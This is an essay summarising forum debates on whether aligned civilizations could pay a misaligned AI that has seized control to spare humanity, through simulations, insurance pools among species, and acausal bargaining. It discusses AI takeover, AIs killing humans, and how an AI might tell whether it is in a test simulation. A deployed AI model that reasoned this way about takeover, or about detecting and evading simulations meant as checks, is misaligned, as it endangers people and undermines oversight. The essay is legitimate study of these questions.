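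He also answered the point about the four histories. An AI that sees an orderly world concludes that the simplest explanation is a long history that began with the big bang, though it can't check this by calculation. An AI in a history that never happened would draw the same conclusion and be wrong, but no such AI exists. Soares called this step a "too-clever-by-half inelegant hack" and noted that nobody has a good theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should weigh such hypotheses. The argument also overlooks the simulated AIs, which do exist and would wrongly conclude by the same reasoning that they were real.

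### The bet and the concession

By then, Matolcsi thought most of Soares's replies were irrelevant. He offered to bet $100 that he was right, with one or three judges reading either the thread or a short summary of both views. Soares accepted with three judges, but they weren't needed because he changed his mind while the two were privately working out exactly what the judges should decide. Matolcsi later recommended such bets for debates that seem endless, because having to write statements for a judge had made this discussion much more productive.

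One of Soares's arguments is that a simulation is itself a physical event. It runs on computers in a branch where the payers succeeded, and the simulated AI has as much measure as those computers, however unlikely its apparent history. So even if the payers' uncertainty is huge, the simulated AI and the planets it receives are no less real.

Instead of inventing worlds, the payers might also be able to look for other species evolving in their own part of the universe and wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI. That AI would be produced by the same physics as every other real one. There may be no such species nearby, and hiding from one might take a lot of resources, but Soares thought the argument only needed this to be possible in some worlds.

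Finally, he accepted that the trade can work even if the simulated worlds are very different from the real ones. If AIs in both kinds of world can't tell which kind they are in, and all of them spare their humans, then AIs as a group end up with more resources. Each can expect to gain, like the two AIs in Matolcsi's example. Soares added the condition that the AIs must not be able to predict any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs. Matolcsi's suffering AI fails this condition, because the payers would never create it.

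Soares called his own argument that the payers couldn't focus on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect" and withdrew his guess about the missing bits. He kept his other objections, including his view that nearby aliens who buy humans from the AI are likely to matter more than any of these schemes.

dxu was not convinced. If the simulators are as uncertain as Soares had said, then most of the worlds they might choose to simulate exist nowhere in the quantum multiverse. A perfect reasoner would therefore expect that, if it were in a simulation, it would probably see something that could never occur in a real branch. If it sees a world that really occurs, this is strong evidence that it is real. In the extreme case, no simulator anywhere has happened to choose that exact world, and the reasoner concludes correctly that it can't be in a simulation. dxu acknowledged that this reasoner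 can tell a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no limited mind can do, and wasn't sure how much of the argument applies to real AIs.

Soares partly agreed. He thought the entropy argument shows that even a superintelligence would struggle to fool another about whether it is in a simulation. If the payers can't fool the AI, simulations will help them far less. He made an exception for payers who use real species in their own region, because then there is no invented world for the AI to detect.

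### If the AI can see through the simulation

Soares's concession therefore supports the simulated version of the deal only while the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that it isn't in one, because simulators can alter what it senses and even what it thinks, and it doesn't know what computers or physics exist outside its world. Soares warned that interfering with an AI's internal checks would make it harder to trade with and would come close to a threat.

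dxu's reasoner knows exactly which worlds occur in the quantum multiverse, while an AI that has just taken over a planet knows very little about this. Matolcsi's terms require it to bind itself at that stage. The doubt is therefore much more serious for an AI that waits until it is a superintelligence before deciding.

After the concession, Matolcsi still wanted the payers to run artificial simulations as well as rescue real species in their region. An AI might eventually notice no friendly aliens within reach and conclude that nobody will reward it. If it knows that civilizations also run simulations it can't detect, it still has a reason to spare its humans.

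If the disguise fails, the payers can still use the version without simulations, in which each branch picks a goal at random. Their errors about goals matter again in that version. They need to estimate how common each goal is among misaligned AIs, but they don't need to know which civilizations died. If misaligned AIs want paperclips in about half of all cases, an estimate of a quarter would be off by only one bit, a factor of two. The errors could still be large if an AI's goals depend on many small accidents of its training. Nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate how predictable those goals are.

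The payers don't have to identify the people either. Each AI already has its own humans, and it earns the payment by sparing them, whoever they are. Paying the AI therefore has an advantage over recreating the lost people at home. One commenter proposed that aligned civilizations simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coins to vary the details, and rescue any simulated humans who are about to be killed. By Soares's original reasoning, nearly all the people they rescued would never have lived outside the simulation. His concession doesn't solve this problem for payers who want to save the people who really died, because giving a simulated person real measure doesn't make them someone from a lost world.

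## An insurance pool among many species

Luckier branches of humanity have an obvious reason to pay for us, but there may be too few of them. Other species would then have to pay, and their reason is less obvious. Soares, in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, saw nothing in decision theory that would make aliens pay to save "particularly foolish and doomed" strangers.

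Greenblatt granted that a species has a clearer reason to pay for its own branches. He then proposed an insurance pool, in which many civilizations share a policy that those that succeed pay for those that fail. A species adopts the policy while it still fears extinction and can't tell how its own AI will turn out. If it succeeds, it pays the AIs that spared the species that failed, but only for species that would have paid if they had succeeded.

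The civilizations in the pool don't sign an agreement. People today can't make their decisions depend on what aliens decide, so the real participant, as Faville pointed out, is the aligned AI that a species builds if it succeeds. That AI has to work out which other civilizations follow the policy.

Matolcsi later wrote that he would now emphasize this view of his proposal more. In his version, young civilizations don't know their chances of success or how large their universe is compared with others. Those that succeed and turn out to be in a large universe pay for the rest. He expects that in practice this would look much like his original plan to reward AIs in simulations.

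### Three planets

Greenblatt's example has three planets of equal measure, each with intelligent life. On each planet, people put the chance of an AI takeover at 50%, and the three outcomes are independent. They would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying, and they know all this about one another. Because the planets are in the same universe, people who avoid a takeover can eventually meet the other planets' AIs and pay them directly.

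Without the pool, the people on each planet have a 1/2 chance of dying. In the pool, they die only if all three planets fail, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The three planets can succeed or fail in eight equally likely combinations. In three of them, a given planet fails and another rescues it. In three others, it succeeds and has to help rescue another planet. Each planet therefore accepts a 3/8 chance of giving up a thousandth of its universe in return for a 3/8 chance of rescue.

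A thousandth of a universe is far more than the planets would need to give. A lone survivor with two AIs to pay could offer each a two-thousandth, which is 2.5 million times what an AI loses from a year's delay. One part in 2.5 billion, split between the two AIs, would be enough to make up for the delay.

### When planets fail together

The result depends heavily on the planets' risks being independent. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be hard for everyone or easy for everyone, and that each planet has a 90% chance of failing if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each planet still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail rises from 12.5% to 36.5%.

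The table shows the probability that every planet fails, leaving nobody to pay. Each planet's own risk is 50% in every row.

| How the risks are related | 3 planets | 10 planets | 10,000 planets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 12.5% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| 90% fail if alignment is hard, 10% if it is easy | 36.5% | 17.4% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% fail if alignment is hard, 0.1% if it is easy | 49.9% | 49.5% | 0.002% |
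| All succeed or all fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A bigger pool helps in every row except the last, but it may leave the survivors with a lot to pay. In the third row, where alignment is hard, only about ten planets in 10,000 succeed, so each of those has 999 AIs to pay.

A pool that included distant regions and other branches could have an enormous number of members. At least one member would then almost always succeed, unless success was impossible for everyone. The important number is the fraction of members that succeed when the problem is hard, because it determines the measure ratio m, as it does for branches of humanity.

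### The smoker who wants insurance

Soares agreed that the three planets would make the deal if they had no other options. But he expects competent species to discover, by thinking a little longer, that they are safer than the others. He compares a species' incompetence to smoking, and the AI that is about to kill it to a tumor. People don't join an insurance pool against cancer with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumor in his throat. The smoker may argue that before anyone looked, any of them could have been the one with the tumor, but the others can answer that they don't smoke. They might still give to his fundraiser as charity.

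Greenblatt replied that the man could have joined at ten, before he started smoking. People do try to buy life insurance early, while they know little about their future health. He also imagined a society of selfish people who each have a one-in-ten chance of owning a galaxy someday. If at age ten they all promise a millionth of any such fortune, those who don't become rich can have very good health insurance. Real people don't insure their whole incomes like this. Greenblatt blames irrationality, legal problems and adverse selection, in which bad risks tend to sign up while good risks stay away.

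In another variation, each planet can find out by thinking that its risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. If all the planets do this before making a deal, the safe ones have no selfish reason to join, and the doomed ones have nobody to pay for them. Each planet's people then face the original 50% chance of death. Agreeing first brings the chance back down to about 1/8, so all the planets would prefer that. Greenblatt compares the result of this thinking to the digit of π in counterfactual mugging, which an updateless agent disregards. An agent that reasons as DiGiovanni does would work out its risk first and then leave the pool if it was safe.

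Greenblatt added that riskier species could pay higher rates. Suppose half the members are careful and have a 1% chance of failing, while the other half are reckless and have a 99% chance. If all winners pay the same, a careful species pays on average for 99 rescues for every one it receives. For a fair exchange, each reckless species that succeeds would have to pay for 99 rescues, and each careful one for only about a hundredth of a rescue. Soares is right that such premiums are high, but if each rescue costs as much as a year's delay, 99 rescues take only about one part in 50 million of the winner's universe. A species could not afford a fair premium if its chance of success were below about one in 5 billion. If the man with the tumor represents such a species, he does have to rely on charity.

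With fair premiums, a pool helps a species that fails in nearly all its branches because of a trait that other species don't share, such as its temperament or politics. A reckless species that succeeds in 1% of its branches through quantum luck doesn't need the pool, because those branches can pay for the other 99%.

### An offer that fails if you think harder

Soares doesn't think good decision theory requires anyone to honor a commitment made in ignorance. He expects successful civilizations to look back at the points where their own history could have gone wrong, search for the AIs that took over in those branches, and pay them. These civilizations would do this because they prefer a reality in which everyone lives and the winners are slightly poorer. The pool requires them to also take into account histories in which their civilization was hopelessly incompetent.

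He compared the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Each member gives up a millionth of its resources, he said, but its decision to join must not depend on how competent it is. A condition like this can be acceptable. For example, if someone offers to pay you for ignoring a late digit of π when you make a decision, you should accept as long as the payment is worth more than you could gain by using the digit.

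Soares thinks competence is different because a species uses it in all its reasoning. A species can hardly evaluate an offer well while ignoring how good it is at evaluating offers, and it would be right to suspect a trick. Soares admitted there is something of a trick here, since humanity is trying to "wish ourselves into a healthier insurance-pool". He also expected nearly everyone willing to join to be in as much trouble as we are. He didn't consider this a decisive argument and noted that nobody has a full theory of how to be updateless about logical facts.

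Greenblatt denied that anyone needs to be tricked. He had in mind a pool of civilizations that seem about as competent as ours, although he conceded that this cutoff is arbitrary. He understood Soares to put the chance of takeover at about 85%. Humanity would then have about a 15% chance of being one of the payers, so it would have something to offer the others.

Faville questioned whether competence is so hard to set aside. The aligned AI makes the decision, and its ability to reason doesn't depend on how likely its makers were to succeed. This answers the worry about judging the offer badly, but the AI of a careful species still has to decide whether its makers would have wanted to share a pool with reckless species.

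### Better uses for the budget

Winners may also have more attractive ways to insure themselves. Soares suggested that they recreate a dead civilization at home. He also imagined a competent civilization in which a few rogues might start an uprising and launch an AI before it is ready. The civilization could probably work out exactly what that AI would want and make it a direct offer. He expects so many opportunities like this that they would use up the insurance budget before anyone considered helping humanity.

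Greenblatt had already considered that species might prefer to make deals with others like themselves. He replied that a species doesn't know whether it belongs to an incompetent group, and if it does, a pool limited to that group could fail completely. It therefore has a reason to want a broader pool.

Soares's example would also use very little of a budget of one millionth of the universe. If the rogues have a 1% chance of success, each surviving branch has to pay for 1/99 of a lost world. To make up for a year's delay there, that branch needs about one part in 500 billion of its universe.

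The civilization may also want the rogue AI to kill fewer people during the takeover. If that restraint lowers the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, each surviving branch has to pay about one part in 10,000 of its universe, which is a hundred times the whole budget. Soares's worry is therefore justified if winners want to prevent violence in their own lost branches, but not if they only want the survivors left alive.

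### How many have to succeed

Soares also thought there was a decent chance that failures across the pool would be "hypercorrelated". Much of the probability he gave to human extinction came from cases where a civilization like dath ilan could solve the alignment problem but Earth isn't close. If Earth pools with aliens that look equally doomed, the pool may be hardly better than one of all the branches of humanity from the past 12,000 years.

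A similar problem arises on a single planet. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses combining several alignment techniques so that people stay safe even if some fail. It points out that the success of this plan depends on the extent to which the techniques fail under different conditions. Species that have never met could likewise choose different techniques and still fail together if the techniques share a weakness.

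Greenblatt asked Soares to consider all the civilizations that seem to him about as competent as ours. He argued that even in the worst tenth of the cases in which we fail, more than 0.1% of these civilizations should keep control of their universes, and they could easily rescue the rest. Greenblatt's own guesses were much more optimistic, though he said he hadn't thought about them very carefully. He put the chance of AI takeover here at 35% and thought 30% of similar civilizations would avoid it even in the worst tenth of cases.

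If exactly 0.1% succeed, each winner has 999 AIs to pay. Compensating them all for a year's delay takes one part in 5 million of the winner's universe, though it could take as much as one part in 33,000 if expanding aliens are 100 million light years away. The thousandth that Greenblatt's three planets were willing to give covers either amount. It also just covers an extra one-in-a-million risk that the AI will be defeated. A millionth covers only the delay when no aliens are nearby.

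So 0.1% is enough to pay a patient AI that is firmly in control and doesn't demand much profit. But to pay an AI for accepting a 1% lower chance of taking over, the winners would have to give almost ten times everything they own. Greenblatt also assumes that successful civilizations don't tend to be in universes with unusually low measure.

Soares summarized the proposal on less favorable terms, in which members give a millionth of their resources and one in a thousand succeeds. The AI spends a thousandth of what it receives on the humans, because the payers are far away, the deal has transaction costs and others are bidding. The humans end up with a trillionth of a universe. Greenblatt called this a reasonable summary. Redwood Research estimates that a trillionth of a universe is about enough to keep people as stored minds but not to keep them physically alive.

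The figure of 0.1% is a guess, and it doesn't follow from Soares's overall odds. As with branches of humanity, almost all such civilizations might succeed if alignment is easy and almost none if it is hard. Greenblatt needs a reason to think their results would vary even if alignment is very hard. One is that separate species probably differ from one another more than branches of humanity do. But the more the pool's members differ, the more of them can tell that they are safer than the rest and would do better outside the pool. A pool of similar species avoids that problem but is more likely to fail all at once.

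Members who can't afford the full price may still be able to save some people. Soares suggested that an AI might toss quantum coins and spare humans in only a small fraction of its branches. If the members can cover a tenth of the full price, for example, they could offer to pay for rescues in a tenth of the branches. Soares expects the fraction to be so small that we should care about it no more than about the possibility of waking up in a rescue simulation after a car crash, but its size depends on how far short of the full price the members fall.

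### Choosing plans at random

In May 2025, a LessWrong user asked whether civilizations should deliberately make their strategies less alike. If one survivor can rescue many others, it may be better for a few to succeed in every situation than for all to succeed or fail together. In the user's example, people on Earth generate a random number on an agreed date. If it falls in the top 5%, they follow Soares and Yudkowsky's advice with less argument and more urgency, and employees resign from AI laboratories that the two consider harmful.

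Suppose exactly one of 20 possible plans works. People give their favorite a 30% chance of working and divide the other 70% equally among the rest. If every branch follows the favorite, there is a 70% chance that nobody survives.

Now suppose that a quantum lottery splits 5% of the branches equally among the other 19 plans. If the favorite fails, one branch in 380 still has the right plan. Each of these branches can make up for a year's delay in all the others by giving one part in 13 million of its universe. The average fraction of branches that succeed falls only from 30% to just under 29%. As the LessWrong user recognized, a total utilitarian could object even to this small drop, because it reduces the expected number of happy lives.

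The idea of choosing at random also appears in work on why we see no aliens. In *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy consider the possibility that every civilization runs into the same unexpected catastrophe even while trying to escape it, like the man in the title's story who flees Damascus to avoid Death and finds Death waiting in the next city. They suggest that humanity might escape by choosing its strategy at random.

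A reader of the forum version of *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* doubted that randomness was the whole answer. If you have to guess which fruit an examiner is thinking of, and you know that an equally smart student has already failed, you should avoid "apple", because that student probably said it. This is good advice if you only care about passing yourself, but the members of an insurance pool just need somebody to pass, so they should try as many fruits as they can, including apples if nobody knows that apples have failed.

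*Even if we lose, we win* applies the idea to quantum branches. It proposes that alignment researchers all pursue a single plan chosen by a quantum random number, because otherwise so few branches might succeed that AIs wouldn't find it worthwhile to leave humans even a solar system. A skeptical reader replied that nobody knows what trade between such distant parties would look like, and that superintelligences with better decision theories might compete to exploit civilizations with worse ones.

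A lottery helps only if people would otherwise choose the same plan in too many branches and one of the alternatives would work. Chance already makes history differ from branch to branch, so their plans may vary without a lottery. And if Earth isn't competent enough to carry out any plan that would work, as Soares fears, choosing among plans at random won't save it.

### Contract or kindness

The pool is a contract, since members help only those who would have helped them. But many people would rescue a dying species without asking for anything in return. Soares noticed that when people talked about buying aliens from the AIs that had killed them and giving them good lives, they rarely added the condition that the aliens would have done the same for humans. He concluded that their motive was mostly kindness, but conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of aliens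 acting under a contract was vanishingly small, when it is "not vanishingly small".

The two motives could produce very different payments. A species that joins a pool decides how much to give while its own survival is at stake, so it may offer as much as it would pay to save itself. A species that is already safe and gives out of kindness offers only what it would give to save strangers. Suppose the first gives a thousandth of its resources and the second a millionth. To make up for a year's delay, species of the first kind would need a combined measure more than one five-millionth that of the lost worlds, while species of the second kind would need more than one five-thousandth.

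A contract also excludes anyone who would have refused to pay, so members have to predict what a dead civilization would have done if it had controlled its universe. If our descendants would keep everything for themselves, as Dai suspects, the pool doesn't cover us. Payers who act out of kindness don't require a species to be willing to pay for others, so they don't need this prediction and could save even a species that had never thought about such deals. But they owe nothing to any particular species and can choose whom to help and how.

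Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, falls somewhere between the two. Helping distant strangers achieve their aims is evidence that others who reason as you do will also help strangers, including some who share your aims. So you have a reason to help even if you can't check whether a particular stranger would have helped you.

Your choice is probably weaker evidence about beings who are less like you. One writer guesses that it is at least a tenth as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share your values. The writer would be surprised if the argument justified giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight of your own. The argument applies mainly to values that concern the universe as a whole, so a species' wish to save its own planet would carry little weight unless many others also cared about such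 rescues.

Both this kind of cooperation and the insurance pool require species to reason similarly about helping one another but build AI differently. No species could count on the others to pay unless they reasoned alike, and none would survive to pay if they all made the same mistakes with AI.

Greenblatt thinks kindness is more likely than insurance to save humanity. His "wild guess" is that insurance has a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risk from AI and a 20% chance on Soares's, assuming kind payers haven't already achieved most of what payment can. Soares gave no number but still expects nearby aliens to matter much more.

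Faville estimated about a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade would let a substantial part of humanity survive a misaligned AI, assuming that nothing cheaper had already done so. He gave another 15% to something resembling evidential cooperation and 10% to related schemes that differ from it more. Faville estimated the chance of survival, while Greenblatt estimated the chance that insurance matters at all, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

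## Rival bidders for the same resources

Aligned civilizations could offer the AI more than it loses by sparing humans and still fail, because someone else might offer it more for a different use of the same resources. Soares, responding to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cited competing offers as one of his main reasons for doubting the deal, and he didn't expect most of them to come from simulators. Anyone who can predict the AI and has something it wants could make an offer, including civilizations and AIs with no interest in humans.

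### Two kinds of competition

Some bidders want matter but don't care which. Their offers make all of the AI's resources more valuable to it, including those it would give up to spare humanity. Other bidders want Earth or its people specifically, and the AI may have to choose between them and the civilizations bidding to spare humanity.

General demand for matter acts like a market price. Let k be what the AI can get for a unit of matter from the best outside offer, compared with what it could make from that matter itself. If other parties will make three planets' worth of paperclips for every planet it uses on their behalf, k is 3. By sparing humans, the AI then loses k × c instead of c, and the condition for the deal becomes

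m × s > k × c

Suppose the payers have a tenth of the measure of the lost worlds and give a millionth of their resources. Without competition, the payment is 500 times what the AI loses from a year's delay. If k is 3, the payment is still about 170 times the loss, and the offer fails only if k is above 500. But if the payers have just a thousandth of the measure of the lost worlds, the offer fails if k is above 5.

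Even this may overstate the problem. If the payers hand over planets, as Matolcsi proposes, the AI can use them to trade with the same outside bidders. The payment is then also worth k times as much, so k cancels out. Faville similarly argued that a profitable deal with humanity's descendants gives the AI more to trade with later, so it hardly competes with ordinary demands on the AI's resources. He allowed for exceptions, since a better deal might require everything the AI has at that moment or depend on how early the AI starts to carry it out. The payers might also restrict what the AI can do with its planets, as Matolcsi does by forbidding torture, which would make the planets less valuable to some AIs.

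Competition for Earth or its people is an auction, won by the bidder whose deal gives the AI the largest net gain. In an invented example, human payers offer ten galaxies, weighted by measure, if the AI leaves people alive. Sparing them delays the AI by a year, which loses it about three galaxies, so its net gain is about seven. Some aliens offer eight galaxies for scans of everyone's brains if the AI leaves nobody alive. If scanning takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, as Greenblatt estimated, the AI gives up only a fiftieth of a galaxy, and the aliens win with a net gain of almost eight.

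| What the AI does | Galaxies it receives | Galaxies it gives up | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores both offers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves people alive | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Scans people and lets them die | 8 | 0.02 | 7.98 |

The aliens win although they offer less. To beat them, the human payers would have to offer more than 10.98 galaxies. But if the aliens dropped their condition, the AI could scan people, leave them alive and collect both payments, for a net gain of 14.98 galaxies. So bidders who want humans are rivals only if the AI can't satisfy them both.

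### Other misaligned AIs

Soares imagined a misaligned AI in another branch that wants staples and would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer here turned its last planet into staples. The staple maximizer's branch may also have more measure than the branch whose humans want to save these people in particular. If such offers exist, a paperclip maximizer can get more paperclips by trading a spare planet than by making paperclips from it.

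It is less clear why the other AI would make the offer. If it has linear values and the two branches have equal measure, it gives up two planets' worth of staples to gain one. If its branch has only a third of the measure of the paperclip maximizer's, its two planets count as two thirds of a planet in the other branch, so it gains from the swap but the paperclip maximizer loses. Whatever the measures, one AI can gain only what the other loses if all planets are equally good for making either product.

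The offer makes sense if planets differ. Suppose the planet here would yield three times as many staples as an ordinary planet, but only the usual number of paperclips. With equal measures, the staple maximizer gives up two planets' worth of staples and gets three, while the paperclip maximizer gives up one planet's worth of paperclips and gets two. The offer could also make sense if the staple maximizer wanted at least a few staples in every branch, as some people want an Earth in every branch. Matolcsi mentions AIs that might agree to make objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews, if that takes less matter than making them separately. He doesn't think such deals would affect the one about Earth.

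Nobody has estimated k. A very high value would require the AI's matter to be far more useful to other parties than the matter they already own, which seems unlikely for ordinary stars and planets spread over billions of galaxies. Soares was more pessimistic in his summary of the insurance pool, assuming that the AI would spend only a thousandth of what it received on humans, partly because of other bidders. The payment would then have to be at least 1,000 times the AI's loss. If payers had a tenth of the lost worlds' measure and gave a millionth of their resources, they couldn't make up for a year's delay, but they could make up for a month's, where the payment would be 6,000 times the loss.

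A commenter asked why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't copy Matolcsi's plan by simulating young AIs and rewarding those that rewrote themselves to want paperclips. Matolcsi replied that he would give up a galaxy for Earth, and that a paperclip maximizer with linear values has no reason to match that offer. Some AIs might care about this universe in a less linear way and bid higher, but he suspects they are rare because they don't already have something here that they want to protect. He therefore thinks it would be hard to outbid humanity "for Earth in particular".

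His argument is strongest when the AI gives up only Earth. If the delay also loses it three galaxies, other bidders may want those galaxies as much as any other galaxies, and the human payers must offer at least the going price. They can, as long as they value Earth's survival at more than that price.

### Counter-simulations

The AI that takes over could become a rival simulator by running the simulations of its own youth that Bushnaq described. He estimated how many it would need to reassure its younger self. Suppose humans win a small fraction p of the branches and run N simulations in each. To keep the chance that a young AI is in a human-run simulation at q, the AIs that win need to run about N × p / q simulations in each of their own branches. These simulations can be short and crude, as long as they fool a young AI.

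But these AI-run simulations don't reduce the reward for sparing humans. Suppose again that humans win one branch in a thousand and run a million simulations there, each of which gives the AI ten planets for sparing humans. In an AI-run simulation, the young AI gets no real planets whatever it does, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible can ignore that case. Out of every thousand branches, 999 real AIs each give up a planet, while a million simulated AIs each receive ten. Sparing humans therefore gains about 10,000 times as many planets as it gives up, with or without the AI-run simulations. Those simulations would reassure only an AI that acts on the most likely explanation of its situation and ignores how much it could gain in the others.

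The victorious AIs would have to pay the simulated AIs that didn't spare their humans to change the decision of an AI that does consider the size of the reward. In this example, each victorious AI would have to pay about 10,000 planets to match the human offer. The planets would still become paperclips, because the AI would be paying copies of its younger self, which also want paperclips. Giving up that many planets for one Earth would be a terrible trade if the recipients had different goals.

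Matolcsi considered a similar strategy for an AI that wants only to survive or to finish a limited task. It might conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times, and grant every copy "eternal life and success". He didn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he still thought such an AI should leave people alive on Earth, because that takes so few resources and would noticeably improve its chances if humans were running the simulation.

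The AI may also lack a motive to run the simulations. By the time it has won, its younger self has already made the decision, so an AI that considers only the effects of its actions would have no reason to run them. An updateless AI might run them as part of a better overall policy, but if it cared about all of reality, it would have compared total payments when it was young and wouldn't have needed reassurance. The strategy therefore seems to require an AI whose way of reasoning changes by the time it wins, or one that cares more about its own copies' experiences than about total resources.

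Even without such an arms race, Bushnaq's comparison with the chocolate pie implies that humans can expect only a share proportional to their chance of winning, however many simulations they run. Greenblatt agreed that humans shouldn't be able to trick AIs out of more than anyone else could, but thought the share "only needs to be quite small for the deal to go through". Matolcsi said he wanted only to trade a slice of humanity's proportional share to save others.

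Unless humans almost never win, they could offer the AI more than it would lose by waiting. If they win one branch in a thousand, they could compensate the AI for up to about a thousandth of each lost universe, or some 20 million galaxies. That is far more than the three galaxies the AI loses by waiting a year.

### Aliens with their own plans for humans

Some aliens might want humans enough to outbid the civilizations trying to spare humanity. Greenblatt considered aliens who would give a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the original human civilization. They could win the bidding, but he was skeptical that they would.

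One reason for doubt is that most uses of humans don't require these particular humans. An alien civilization that wants human workers, subjects or entertainers could design its own. It would have reason to pay for people from a lost world only if it cared where they came from, as a collector cares about the origin of a relic. An AI elsewhere that learned from its training data to want humans would have its own humans to copy.

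Greenblatt also pointed out that bidders may not have to compete for uploads, because the AI can copy them for free. It could give one copy to the ritual-minded aliens and another to a rescuer, and still leave the living people alone. The aliens' payment would then help fund the scanning.

Greenblatt acknowledged that people might object to having copies of themselves used this way. To prevent this, human payers would have to buy exclusive rights. In the auction example without the aliens' condition, the AI gains 7.98 galaxies by selling the scans, so the human payers would have to add at least that much to their offer. Each additional alien buyer would raise the price of exclusivity, but not the price of keeping people alive.

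### Successors of crows and crocodiles

In some branches, evolution on Earth may have produced a different technological species. A commenter thought such a species might be a far more powerful trading partner than humanity because its history split from ours so long ago. The main example was the pseudosuchians, a group of reptiles that includes crocodiles and flourished in the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago.

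Suppose, using the commenter's made-up numbers, that these reptiles had a 20% chance of evolving into a civilization with an aligned AI. Suppose also that 5% of the branches that start from the Triassic lead to humans, and only 0.01% to humans with an aligned AI. The reptiles' descendants would then have 2,000 times as much measure to pay with. The commenter thought the same argument might apply to crows or whales. An AI can predict human payers more easily because it has humans to study. Still, the commenter thought that going from trading with nobody to trading with hypothetical humans was a larger step than going from those humans to hypothetical crows.

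Matolcsi doubts that these species would care enough about our Earth to bid. If crows had built an industrial civilization while primates never got beyond baboons, he wouldn't expect many humans in other branches to reward the crows for treating the baboons well. People don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, although baboons are closer relatives. Human payers may include people who lived through the arrival of powerful AI and remember fearing that it would kill their families. Crows 50 million years ago had no such fear, and didn't wish for a promise that would protect their relatives.

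This is a good reason to expect crows' successors to pay little for living crows, but they could still compete for ordinary matter. If they have 2,000 times humanity's measure, even a weak interest could produce a large offer. Whether that offer raised k would depend on whether they could use the AI's matter better than their own, as with the staples.

If the reptiles cared about their relatives on Earth, they might well be humanity's allies. An AI that keeps Earth livable for people can keep it livable for crows and crocodiles with little further delay, so the reptiles and the civilizations trying to spare humanity would be compensating it for much the same delay. The two groups would conflict only if the reptiles wanted an Earth without people, or wanted the AI to protect their relatives from people in ways that people wouldn't accept.

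Some participants thought the argument also applied to humans today. If an AI should spare humans in the hope of a reward from humanity's successors, then perhaps people should treat crows well in the hope of a reward from the crows' successors. Matolcsi agreed that this gives people a little extra reason to treat animals well, but he thought the AI's reason to be kind to humans was much stronger.

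### Wide coalitions

The commenter who asked about paperclip simulations also wondered whether an AI with many possible trading partners would adopt a goal that satisfied as many of them as possible. Humans would then need some weight in that common goal, but would not have to outbid each rival separately.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers a "cosmic host", the entity or group whose preferences and agreements prevail across all of reality. Its members might be galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Like Matolcsi's payers, they could influence an AI in a place they can't reach. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms that newcomers have reason to follow.

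A coalition could divide influence among its members in many ways. Bostrom's examples include one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of usable energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. The choice could matter a great deal to humans. If votes depend on energy and humans seldom keep control of their universe, they will have few votes. Bostrom warns that a young civilization shouldn't pick the rule it likes best and insist on it.

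Bostrom suggests that the host may prefer newcomers whose goals a limited amount of resources can satisfy, which could give humans an advantage that doesn't depend on their power. He thinks human values are like this, since people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources, the host might therefore prefer civilizations to solve the alignment problem. But if failed alignment usually produces AIs with the same goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, they might welcome another one.

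Bostrom discusses which kind of AI the host would like a civilization to build, and he doesn't say what the host would ask of a misaligned AI that has already won. But the same preference could help humans in that case too, because a coalition could give them most of what they want by leaving them Earth, while a staple maximizer would want more however much it received.

Evidential cooperation is an alternative to separate bids. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Each person earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. But if they all reason the same way, they will all make the same choice,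 which earns them $38 each if they cooperate and $5 each if they defect.

Oesterheld argues that similar reasoners in a large enough universe are in the same position. They would all do best by maximizing the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with the weights set so that everyone gains equally from the compromise.

An AI that followed this policy would spare people if leaving them alive added more to the weighted sum than three galaxies of anything else, rather than sell to the highest bidder. It might spare them even if aligned civilizations had too few resources to compensate it, provided that enough cooperators cared about worlds like ours. It might also refuse a high bid from a single party if the deal harmed everyone else. The result would depend on the weights, and on whether the AI reasons enough like distant civilizations for its choice to be evidence about theirs.

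The writer Scott Alexander has imagined that advanced civilizations in separate universes simulate one another, align their values and merge into a single godlike being that follows the moral law. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, rejects this. He argues that telling a simulated universe from a real one is a problem, and that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. If he is right, distant parties can neither bid against humanity nor make the AI an offer to spare it.

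For people in a lost world, it doesn't matter much who pays for them to live well, as long as someone does. Soares thinks that if a distant party does win the bidding, it is more likely to be "some alien coalition of kind distant trade partners" than a surviving branch of humanity. Surviving humans might belong to that coalition and contribute only a small part of the payment.

### Why an easily swayed AI is no bargain

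An AI that cares only about surviving, or that judges its situation by counting simulations, might seem much easier to influence than a paperclip maximizer, because it might give up far more than a planet for a small reward. Matolcsi hoped that such an AI would hand the world back to people if human simulators guaranteed its survival. Greenblatt replied that other simulators could ask for the same universe.

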